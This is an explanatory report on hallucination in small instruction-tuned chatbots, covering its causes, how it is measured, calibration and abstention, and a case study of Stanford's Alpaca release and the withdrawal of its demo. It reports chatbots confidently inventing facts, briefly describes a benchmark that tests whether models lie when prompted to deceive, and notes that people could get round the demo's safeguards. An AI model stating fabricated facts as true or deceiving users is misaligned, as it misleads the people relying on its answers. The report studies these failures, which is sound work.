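# Hallucination in small instruction-tuned chatbots: causes, measurement and release

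## What hallucination is and how a small chatbot is made

In work on language models, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose a visitor to a small harbour town asks the chatbot on their phone when the lighthouse was first lit. The chatbot replies that keepers lit the lamp on 14 March 1871 and that the engineer Thomas Hargreave designed the tower. In fact, the lighthouse was first lit in 1858, and no engineer of that name ever worked there. The visitor cannot tell this from the reply, which is grammatical, gives an exact date, and has the same tone the chatbot would use to name the capital of France.

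Large commercial systems also hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that three popular chatbots gave wrong answers instead of "I don't know" when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A small model can store fewer facts, so it more often lacks the answer to a question.

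### What studies count

Two studies can both report a hallucination rate but count different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that how hallucination is defined affects what a test measures.

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to count false statements about the world, which Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call "factuality hallucinations" in *Stick to What You Know*. In one of their tests, a small model writes biographies of 500 people. Other models split each biography into individual claims and check each one against the person's Wikipedia page, leaving out claims they cannot settle. The lighthouse reply would yield two claims, the date and the designer, both false.

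Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, the extra training that turns it into a chatbot. They question the untuned model repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and pick out the facts it gets right every time. They keep some of those facts out of the fine-tuning data and ask about them again afterwards. If the untuned model reliably gave the correct date, 1858, and the chatbot gives 1871, they count that as a hallucination. They don't count the same error if the untuned model had never learned the date, so a chatbot could pass this test perfectly and still invent answers about facts it never learned.

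Then there are questions that have no answer to give. Suppose the visitor asks who designed the town's second lighthouse, and the town has only one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer has changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
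- the context lacks a detail that the answer needs;
- the asker's meaning is unclear.

In one of the benchmark's examples, a dog is on 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model fails if it names a dose. The benchmark also covers some overconfident answers that aren't strictly hallucinations, such as a flat verdict on a moral dilemma, which isn't factually false. The test needs to include ordinary questions, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by declining everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used the benchmark to test a model with 4 billion parameters on 8,220 prompts, of which 3,678 were unanswerable.

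### What hallucination is not

If the visitor pastes in a leaflet that gives the year as 1858, asks for a summary and gets 1871 back, the model has contradicted the text it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "intrinsic" hallucination and gives the example of a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects an Ebola vaccine that it approved in the source article. Anyone with the source can catch that error. The lighthouse question was closed-book, meaning that the model had to answer from memory without documents or search, and the user had nothing to compare the reply with.

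Under the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. The benchmark's test asks a model a question neutrally, to find out what the model treats as true, and then again under a prompt that gives it a reason to deceive. A mismatch between the two answers counts as a lie. The lighthouse chatbot was given no reason to deceive and had no true date to hide.

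If a user asks for the wording of a fake brass plaque for a film set, the chatbot's answer isn't a hallucination either, because the user asked for something false and knows it is false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts false answers given on instruction as lying, which is a slightly broad use of the word, but it also distinguishes them from hallucination.

Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation". In psychiatry, as *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains, it means a false memory that fills a gap, without any intention to deceive. That describes the lighthouse reply better than "hallucination", which means seeing things that are not there. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, asked the field to choose its metaphor more carefully. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*,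 defined a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes when the question is repeated. For example, a chatbot described in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model that repeats a popular misconception every time is not confabulating in this sense, and asking it again will not expose the error. "Hallucination" covers both cases and has become the usual term.

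### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text is "keepers first lit the lamp in 1858" and the model gave "1858" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7.

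Nothing in this sum marks a statement as true or false. According to OpenAI, the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to infer the rest. The training text contains thousands of sentences with the form "the lighthouse opened in", but perhaps only one gives this lighthouse's date, so the model is most likely to get rare facts wrong.

This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if writing a quiz sheet. Making a base model is expensive even at small sizes. The research institute Ai2 released a family of small base models on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, which took about a week on 16 machines with eight graphics processors each. Most people who want their own chatbot therefore start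 from a base model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download and run.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest form of instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to answer requests. The maker collects prompts, writes or obtains a good answer to each, and continues training the model on the pairs. The penalty is the same as before, though makers commonly count it only on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. SFT uses far less data than the first stage. Becker and colleagues used 3,468 pairs. They observe that a factual training answer teaches both facts and a manner of answering, including when to answer, in how much detail and how confidently. A few thousand confident, specific answers can teach a model to sound confident and specific about everything.

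A base model has no built-in format for a conversation between two people, so its maker adds a chat template, a fixed set of markers around each turn. In the example for Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026), one marker and the word "user" open the question, and a second marker closes it. The opening marker then appears again with the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. In effect, it is completing a transcript in which an assistant is about to reply, and in nearly all the transcripts it trained on, the assistant did reply. Small formatting details can also affect accuracy. Sood and Savelka cite multiple-choice tests in which the handling of a single space after "Answer:" shifted accuracy by up to 11%.

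Larger developers add further training stages. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred one more likely. In training by verifiable reward, a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a maths problem, and the model is rewarded if it is right. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a series of models with 8 billion parameters after each stage. SFT and preference training mostly made the models better at declining unanswerable questions, but SFT made them much worse at declining questions whose context lacked a needed detail. The reward stage then undid some of the overall improvement.

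A cheap chatbot is usually made by fine-tuning a downloaded base model on thousands or tens of thousands of prompt-response pairs, formatted with a chat template. It gets no preference or reward training, and it often cannot look things up. Stanford's Alpaca, released in March 2023 with a public demo that was soon taken down, was one such chatbot.

In the biography test, Becker and colleagues' model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base with ordinary SFT, declined to write about 4 of the 500 people, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims about the rest. Alibaba's own fully trained chatbot of the same size declined 243 times, and Wikipedia supported about 60% of its claims. Alibaba also used different data, so the comparison doesn't show which stage made the difference. More SFT alone does not seem to help. After SFT on a much larger set of pairs, the same base model declined once, and Wikipedia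 supported 34% of its claims.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about lighthouses and is 70% confident in each answer. It is calibrated on these questions if seven answers are right, and overconfident if only four are. Judging a real model would take more than ten questions. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from how far its repeated answers agree, or by asking it for a percentage.

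Calibration is different from accuracy and does not by itself prevent false answers. A calibrated chatbot that gets seven of ten answers right still tells the user three falsehoods if it states all ten flatly. Kalai and colleagues note that next-word training pushes a model towards calibration and that base models show forms of it in tests. A usable signal of doubt may therefore exist before fine-tuning. Whether that signal survives and reaches the user depends on fine-tuning and the steps that follow it.

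A model can act on the signal by abstaining, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as in "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues also count partial answers and answers that point out what is missing as abstention. They distinguish abstention from policy refusals, where a model may be able to explain how to pick a lock but declines to do so.

Abstention works only if confidence varies from question to question. If a chatbot has 70% confidence in each of ten answers, it can't use confidence to pick out the three wrong ones. If it instead has 90% confidence in five and 50% in the other five, the expected total is still seven right answers, but answering only the first five should give four or five right answers and at most one wrong one. Abstaining on the other five avoids two or three wrong answers and loses two or three right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how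 a test or a user weighs a wrong answer against no answer.

The effect can be large. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported nearly equal accuracy for two of its models, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

A small model can still abstain when it can't answer a question. OpenAI points out that a small model that cannot understand Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that understands a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

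### Small models in 2026

"Small" has no agreed meaning. Sood and Savelka list papers whose ranges run from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, from 1 to 9 billion, and up to about 30 billion. In this report it means roughly 1 to 14 billion, which covers the models in the experiments above and those that companies now build for phones and laptops. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory many phones have. Compressed models need less. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model compressed to 3.9 gigabytes, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro but, with 27 billion parameters, is not small by this report's definition.

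People use small models because they respond quickly, work without an internet connection and keep data on the device. Chrome uses one, Gemini Nano, to summarise pages, and Apple runs its own on its devices (*As We May Search*, 2026). In July 2026 Google adapted a version of its open Gemma 4 family to the chip in Pixel phones. Its uses include offline trip planning and recipe suggestions (Bonggolto, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, 2026). Running a model on the device helps protect privacy but does not guarantee it, because logs and telemetry can still expose what a user typed (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026).

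Working offline also has a drawback. When a traveller with no signal asks a chatbot on their phone about a lighthouse, neither the traveller nor the chatbot can look up whether the answer is right. Developers see a similar problem in software. *Less Is More* (2026), on putting small models into a mobile game, lists validly formatted output with the wrong content as one of their typical failures.

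The developer of such a chatbot first finds out which facts the base model has learned. They then decide whether to take the training answers from a stronger model, and fit those answers to what the base model has learned. Training should preserve those facts and teach the model to indicate when it lacks an answer. The developer then measures how often the chatbot fabricates, decides what to release and under what conditions to withdraw it, and writes the accompanying warnings and documentation.

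## The Alpaca release and the withdrawal of its demo

On 13 March 2023, a team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models announced Alpaca, a model intended for academic study. Five PhD students and three faculty members had built it in under two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT with less than $600* (2023). Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues complained in the announcement, *Alpaca*, that researchers had no easily accessible model similar in ability to closed models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. So they used text-davinci-003 to generate training data and fine-tuned a small Meta model on it. Alpaca is therefore an imitation model, meaning one fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers.

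### The recipe

The base model was LLaMA 7B, which has seven billion parameters. Meta had released it earlier that year for non-commercial research, granting access case by case.

The team then needed tens of thousands of example requests with answers, which are expensive to commission from people. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had shown in *Self-Instruct* how to get a language model to write them. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and the model continued the list with new ones. The model then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it chose the category first, because when it wrote the input first it tended to favour one category, for example by writing mostly correct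 sentences for an exercise in spotting grammatical errors.

A program filtered the results before adding them to the pool. It dropped instructions that shared too much wording with existing ones, that were too long or too short, or that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model cannot handle. It also dropped outputs that repeated the input, and examples that paired the same input with different outputs. That last rule can catch contradictions. None of the rules checks whether an answer is true, so an example that dates the harbour town's lighthouse to 1871 would pass them all.

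One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. Wang and colleagues argued that the flawed examples were still useful, since most had the right format or were partly right. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to teach a base model to follow instructions at all, but it is less reassuring about facts, because a model trained on an example with the right format and a wrong date learns the wrong date along with the format.

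For Alpaca, Stanford started from the same 175 tasks but simplified the method. The team requested 20 instructions at a time, dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks and generated only one example per instruction. The biggest change was using text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, instead of the base model GPT-3 that Wang and colleagues had used. The team generated 52,002 examples for under $500.

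Because a stronger model wrote the outputs, the share that were correct was probably higher than 58%, but the team published no check of their accuracy. *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, the datasheet by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, acknowledges that some instructions may have no good response. The dataset still pairs those instructions with responses, and fine-tuning treats the responses as correct.

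Web links caused some of the clearest errors. Text-davinci-003 could not open web pages, but it wrote some instructions that depended on them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which accompanies a version of the data that volunteers corrected, includes an instruction to summarise an article in 200 words. The input is only the address of a BBC page, and the output is an invented summary about protests in Belarus. Training on such examples rewards a model for summarising pages whose text it was not given. The volunteers made their corrections partly by hand and partly with rules, according to *Donkii* (2023). Nobody has published a full count of the false answers, but when ChatGPT rated the examples for accuracy in *AlpaGasus* (2023), only 9,229 passed the cut-off.

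For fine-tuning, the team put each example in a fixed template whose last sentence was "Write a response that appropriately completes the request." Training went through the data three times in batches of 128, updating the model's parameters about 1,200 times. It took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost under $100. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who advised the students, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model remained "a key bottleneck".

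### The 90–89 comparison

To evaluate Alpaca, the team used 252 instructions that Wang and colleagues had written to reflect what users want, such as help with emails, social media posts and office software. The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

Taori and colleagues were "quite surprised" by this and acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. The two figures add up to 179, and the announcement does not explain the other 73 instructions, which may have been ties. With 179 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 179), or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 58%. That interval does not account for possible bias among the judges, who had built one of the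 two models. Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* notes that the team trained only one model of each size, so it could not tell how much a second training run would have differed.

In May 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues, a group that included most of the Alpaca team, reported a larger test in *AlpacaFarm*. They gave both models 805 instructions and paid crowdworkers to choose between the answers. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca's answer 40.7% of the time. The judges and most of the instructions were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the tie overstated Alpaca's performance.

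Neither test could show how often Alpaca fabricated. In a pairwise comparison, the judge only picks the better answer. If one model dates the lighthouse to 1871 and the other to 1865, one answer wins even though both dates are wrong. A judge who doesn't know the date has to go by something like fluency or detail. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and warned that pairwise tests give little insight into how two models differ. A model that replied "I don't know when it was lit" would probably lose to one that gave a confident date.

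Wang and colleagues had guarded against some of this when they used the same 252 instructions. The people who wrote the instructions judged the answers, because many tasks needed expertise. They used a four-level scale that had a level for relevant answers with significant errors, whereas the Alpaca team reported only wins and losses.

The choice of instructions also affects the score. An email declining an invitation contains hardly any facts to get wrong, so a model can offset losses on factual questions with wins on emails. Suppose 20 of 200 instructions ask for facts, and Alpaca loses all 20 by getting the facts wrong. If it wins 100 of the other 180 comparisons, the final score is 100 to 100. Something like this may have happened, because the team found the two models level in the test but noticed, when trying Alpaca by hand, that it seemed to hallucinate more.

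### What the team disclosed at launch

In the Alpaca announcement, Taori and colleagues wrote that hallucination seemed to be a common failure mode for the model, "even compared to text-davinci-003". In their example, Alpaca was asked for the capital of Tanzania and answered Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city. They explained that Dar es Salaam was the capital until Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

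The Alpaca team gave no hallucination rate, and one example isn't enough to identify the cause. LLaMA may have learned the wrong capital from old or careless text, or it may have learned the right one and lost it in fine-tuning. Repeatedly asking LLaMA the question before fine-tuning could have distinguished between these explanations, but the team reported no such test. They attributed Alpaca's other likely limitations to both the base model and the fine-tuning data.

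The announcement also showed Alpaca writing misinformation, which is a different problem because the falsehood came from the request, as with the film-set plaque. In that example, which Futurism's *Stanford pulls down ChatGPT clone* also described, Alpaca explained why 42 is the best random seed for training an AI model. A random seed is the arbitrary number that starts a random number generator, and no value is best in general. Taori and colleagues presented the text as proof that people could use Alpaca to produce well-written falsehoods.

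Stanford disclosed less in the project's other documents. An early version of the code repository's front page, which still linked to the live demo, warned that the team had not yet fine-tuned Alpaca "to be safe and harmless" and asked users to be cautious, but it did not mention false answers. The model card described Alpaca as "on par with text-davinci-003" and did not mention false answers either.

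### The safeguards and the argument for release

The public demo had three safeguards:

- a content filter, which used OpenAI's moderation service to block text that OpenAI's policies class as harmful;
- a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a detector estimate whether Alpaca wrote a text;
- terms of use, which limited the demo to non-commercial purposes and to uses that LLaMA's licence allowed.

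The moderation filter, watermark and terms of use do not check whether an answer is true. The filter would not stop "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam", because the sentence contains nothing hateful, violent or sexual, even though the capital is Dodoma. The watermark would mark the sentence as Alpaca's whether or not it was correct. The terms restrict only the user, and a student who asks a permitted question about geography could still get a false answer.

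The team also asked visitors to flag failures in the demo. Only this part of the arrangement could catch a false answer, and it worked only if the visitor already knew the right answer or looked it up.

Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing their recipe would show how cheaply anyone, "including bad actors", could build such a model. They released the project openly because they expected the news to prompt defensive work and thought academics needed a shared model and dataset to run controlled experiments. They also argued that releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk once the recipe was public, because the recipe was so simple.

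The Alpaca team's own figures support the last step of the argument for the data, since an imitator could have generated a similar set for under $500 if the team had withheld it. The argument doesn't justify publishing the recipe in the first place. The team justified that by judging that the benefits to research outweighed the risks, but offered no way to measure either.

Alpaca's developers listed harmful content, spam, fraud and disinformation as dangers of the demo. Its safeguards, which were a content filter, a watermark and terms of use, might plausibly reduce these dangers. The developers discussed hallucination separately, as a limitation of the model, and did not list wrong answers to honest questions among the demo's dangers.

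They also admitted that people could get round the safeguards by using the weights once they were released or by training their own copy. The second route was open by 16 March, when the programmer Simon Willison linked to a guide from the company Replicate, which had already trained its own Alpaca. Willison (2023) wrote in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* that anyone could repeat the training by renting one or more A100s for a few hours. Stanford's demo was still running then.

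### How the demo ended

The Stanford Daily reported on 2 April that the demo had closed on 21 March, "less than a week" after the release. But the team had announced Alpaca eight days before the closure, and described the demo as already running. The team added a line to the top of the announcement stating that the demo "is now disabled", and called it "suspended until further notice" on the repository's front page, but dated neither notice.

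In the added note, the team said it had mostly achieved its goal of making the research accessible. It cited "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" as further reasons for closing the demo, but did not cite hallucination.

Several headlines, however, gave hallucination as a reason for the withdrawal. AI Business' *That Was Fast* continued its headline with "Stanford Yanks Alpaca Demo for Hallucinating", above a subheading that quoted the costs and the content filters. Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* acknowledged further down that there was "no word about exactly what went wrong". At the technology site TechSpot, Jeffrey attributed the word "hallucinations" to Stanford in *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns*. The news site Voicebot mentioned only safety and cost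 in its headline of 27 March, *Stanford Closes Meta LLaMA-Based Alpaca Generative AI Demo Over Safety and Cost* (2023).

These articles add little independent evidence. Gizmodo, TechSpot and Futurism all took Stanford's statement from The Register. AI Business received a statement directly, but the wording was the same. Its article asserts that the team took Alpaca down because it hallucinated so much, but its only source for this is the statement, which doesn't give that reason. Jeffrey's article quotes the launch-day warning about hallucination alongside the closing statement, which may explain the confusion, since a reader could easily take the warning as the reason for the closure.

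The timing also counts against hallucination as the main reason for the withdrawal, since the team knew about the problem before launch, published an example and opened the demo anyway. By contrast, the team had relied on the content filter and later declared it inadequate, probably because it let through text it should have stopped.

That reading is still an inference. The team gave no examples of what the filter missed and no figure for the hosting bill, and did not indicate which reason mattered more. Seeing many false answers may have added to the team's discomfort. Jeffrey guessed that the remark about filters was "code for" the internet having ruined the model.

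The demo's logs might settle the matter, but the public has seen very little of them. Dubois and colleagues later selected 200 realistic instructions from the logs by hand for their own research. They excluded any with personal information and any toxic or unsafe questions, which suggests that visitors had sent some but doesn't show how Alpaca replied. The demo's terms of use prevented them from publishing even the 200 they kept, and nobody has published a count of the false answers that Alpaca gave to the public.

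### What stayed public

Only the hosted chatbot was withdrawn, while the 52,002 examples, the code that generated them and the fine-tuning code remained on GitHub. By 2 April more than 2,400 users had made their own copies of the repository, and Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published Alpaca-LoRA, a version that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. The Stanford Daily reported that this version had its own live demo.

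The weights came later because Alpaca's parameters were a modified copy of LLaMA's, which Meta did not allow others to redistribute freely, and the team had said it would release them only with Meta's permission. Jeffrey was therefore wrong to tell readers in March that they could still retrieve the model from GitHub, where they could get only the means to make one.

The team solved this by publishing the difference between the two models' weights. If a parameter was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.52 in Alpaca, the file would contain 0.02. The file is useless alone, but, as Stanford explains in its instructions, anyone with LLaMA's weights can add the two together to recover Alpaca exactly. The commit history of tatsu-lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) begins on 13 April, a little over three weeks after the demo closed. People who rebuilt the model this way, or trained their own, got whatever tendency Alpaca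 had to fabricate, but not the demo's content filter or watermark unless they added them.

The project is still available. In May 2026 the repository had about 30,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and nearly 4,000 copies, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stanford Alpaca*, last updated in March 2026, lists the data and code as public and the weights as available through the difference file. According to the datasheet, the team has no plan to update the data, even to correct errors. A developer who wants the examples without the invented BBC summary has to know about the volunteers' version and download that instead.

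## Finding out what the base model knows

The Alpaca team did not report testing what LLaMA knew before fine-tuning it. Theory and published tests show roughly where a base model's knowledge has gaps, but a developer has to question the model to find out whether it knows a particular fact.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

OpenAI points out that if every sentence in the training text were true, a model could trivially avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating training documents word for word. Next-word training instead rewards a model for matching the whole distribution of text, including text it has not seen. A model that has learned that a year follows "the lighthouse opened in" has to spread its probability over years. If the training text never gave this lighthouse's date, most of that probability goes to wrong years.

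Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a finished text and decide whether it is valid. Half the texts in this task come from the training distribution, the full range of text from which the training data is a sample, and are all valid. The other half are false texts chosen at random. The language model doubles as the classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. The bound is:

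err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts, and |V| is how many there are.
- E is the set of plausible but false texts, and |E| is how many there are.
- err is the probability that the model writes a text from E.
- err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of texts that the model classifies wrongly when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ concerns the texts that the model accepts. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the training distribution.

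The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. If the model accepts a false text, it writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The other mistake is rejecting valid texts. The model gives the rejected texts, as a group, the same probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. Each valid text in the group gets at most 1/|E|, so together the valid texts get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the group's probability must go to false texts.

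Suppose each text states the day of the year on which one of 100 lighthouses opened, and the lighthouses come up equally often. Each lighthouse has one correct day and 364 wrong ones, so there are 100 true texts and 36,400 false ones. Suppose also that the model has learned 70 of the dates and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days for each of the other 30 lighthouses.

The model gives each of the 70 learned dates a probability of 1/100, far above the threshold of 1/36,400, so it accepts them. It gives every text about the other 30 lighthouses a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold, so it rejects them all, including the 30 true ones. Those 30 are 30% of the valid half of the task, so err_iiv is 0.15. The term |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The accepted texts have a total probability of 0.70 under both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore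 2 × 0.15 − 0.003, or 29.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.30 × 364/365, or 29.9%.

Next-word training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave its accepted texts a total probability of 0.80 when they make up only 0.70 of the distribution, training could lower its average penalty just by scaling that probability down. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration.

### Facts that appear once

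For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues replace err_iiv with the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which a developer could count if that text were open. They argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If one entry in five so far in a long random series of obituaries and biographies is about a person who has come up only once, then about one in five of the next entries will be about somebody new. The number of facts seen once can therefore be used to estimate how much the text has missed, and the model is predicted to make its errors on the missed facts. In a supplement to the paper, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact it sees, even once, and guesses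 evenly about the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen once. A real network may also fail to retain some of those facts, and would then do worse.

The full result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest of these sets, which is 364 for birthdays. The result holds with at least 99% probability. The term with N matters more than the 20% example suggests. With sr at 0.20 and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and at least about 18% for 100 million.

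The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. Each correct answer must be random and independent of the others, so that it can't be inferred from anything else in the text. Birthdays come close. A lighthouse's opening year fits less well, because a model might narrow it down from the dates of the harbour or the railway. Users must also ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect more errors when that assumption fails.

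Adding honest "I don't know" replies to the training text does not remove the bound. A calibrated base model reproduces such replies as often as they occur in the text, whether or not it has learned the fact.

A model trained to abstain can escape it, however. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the lighthouse model to answer "I don't know" about the 30 dates it never learned. Its error rate falls to zero. It still rejects the 30 true dates, so err_iiv stays at 0.15, but it now gives 0.30 of its probability to a reply that was not in the training distribution. That raises δ to 0.30, and the right-hand side of the first bound drops just below zero, so the bound allows any error rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained chatbot to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, though its confidence in its answers can still match how often they are right.

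### Why small models know less

The theorem for facts seen once would apply even to a model with unlimited memory. Kalai and colleagues note that the theorem does not explain why models invent book and article references, since most publications are mentioned in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network can store. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained models on them from scratch. They calculated how many bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. A birth date in their data had 67,200 possible values, which is about 16 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter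 after 100 times.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate exceeds the content of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. A small model therefore has room for one lighthouse's opening date, but probably lacks it because the training text rarely repeats the date and surrounds it with a lot of other material. In their experiments, when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they appeared 1,000 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, similar to a site's name on a web page, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

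Compression can also reduce how much knowledge a model stores. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce the models' capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, with the method Allen-Zhu and Li used, cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A developer who plans to compress a chatbot for a phone should therefore test the compressed version.

In real models, factual accuracy rises with size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on up to 1,400 factual questions. The questions fall into seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the river that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into. For the 93 open-weight models that Li used to fit the trend, accuracy was roughly 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters). This gives about 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 38% for 7 billion and 54% for 70 billion.

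These percentages don't predict how a chatbot will do on users' questions, because every level counts equally and the questions in the hardest levels are very obscure. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 98% of the questions in each of the two easiest levels, 64% in the third, 36% in the fourth and no more than 15% in any of the others. Li's score also counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that refuses when unsure scores lower than one that knows the same facts but guesses.

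Choosing a newer base model of the same size does not seem to add much factual knowledge. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no significant improvement in factual knowledge over time after accounting for size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, however, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a given size. A small model from 2026 may therefore reason far better than one from 2023 without knowing more facts.

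Models are particularly weak on opening dates. Li reports wrong-answer rates of 37–47% on questions about founding years, against under 1% on capitals. A model can answer with any plausible four-digit number, and a place's fame helps less than one might expect, because thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge but few give the year it opened. For well-known institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the year only 47%.

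*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the academic references that models gave on 24 topics. An automated service could fully verify 30% of the references from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% from one with 70 billion and 72% from one with 405 billion. The smallest of these three models' correct references were to more heavily cited papers, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the largest. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters mostly filled in a template. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

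Across 16 models, model size alone explained 42% of the variation in reference quality, and the number of publications on the topic explained another 18%. The study is observational, and the researchers could not see the training data, so they used the number of publications as a proxy for how often a topic appeared in it. One of the researchers co-founded the verification service, but the others carried out the human checks of its accuracy.

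*NanoKnow* (2026) avoids the problem of hidden training data by using small models whose training text is public. Without documents, larger models were more accurate. Giving the models a passage from the training text that contained the answer raised accuracy on one question set 2.4-fold for the smallest models and 1.9-fold for the largest. The models had often failed to recall answers that were in their training text.

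### Sorting facts into known and unknown

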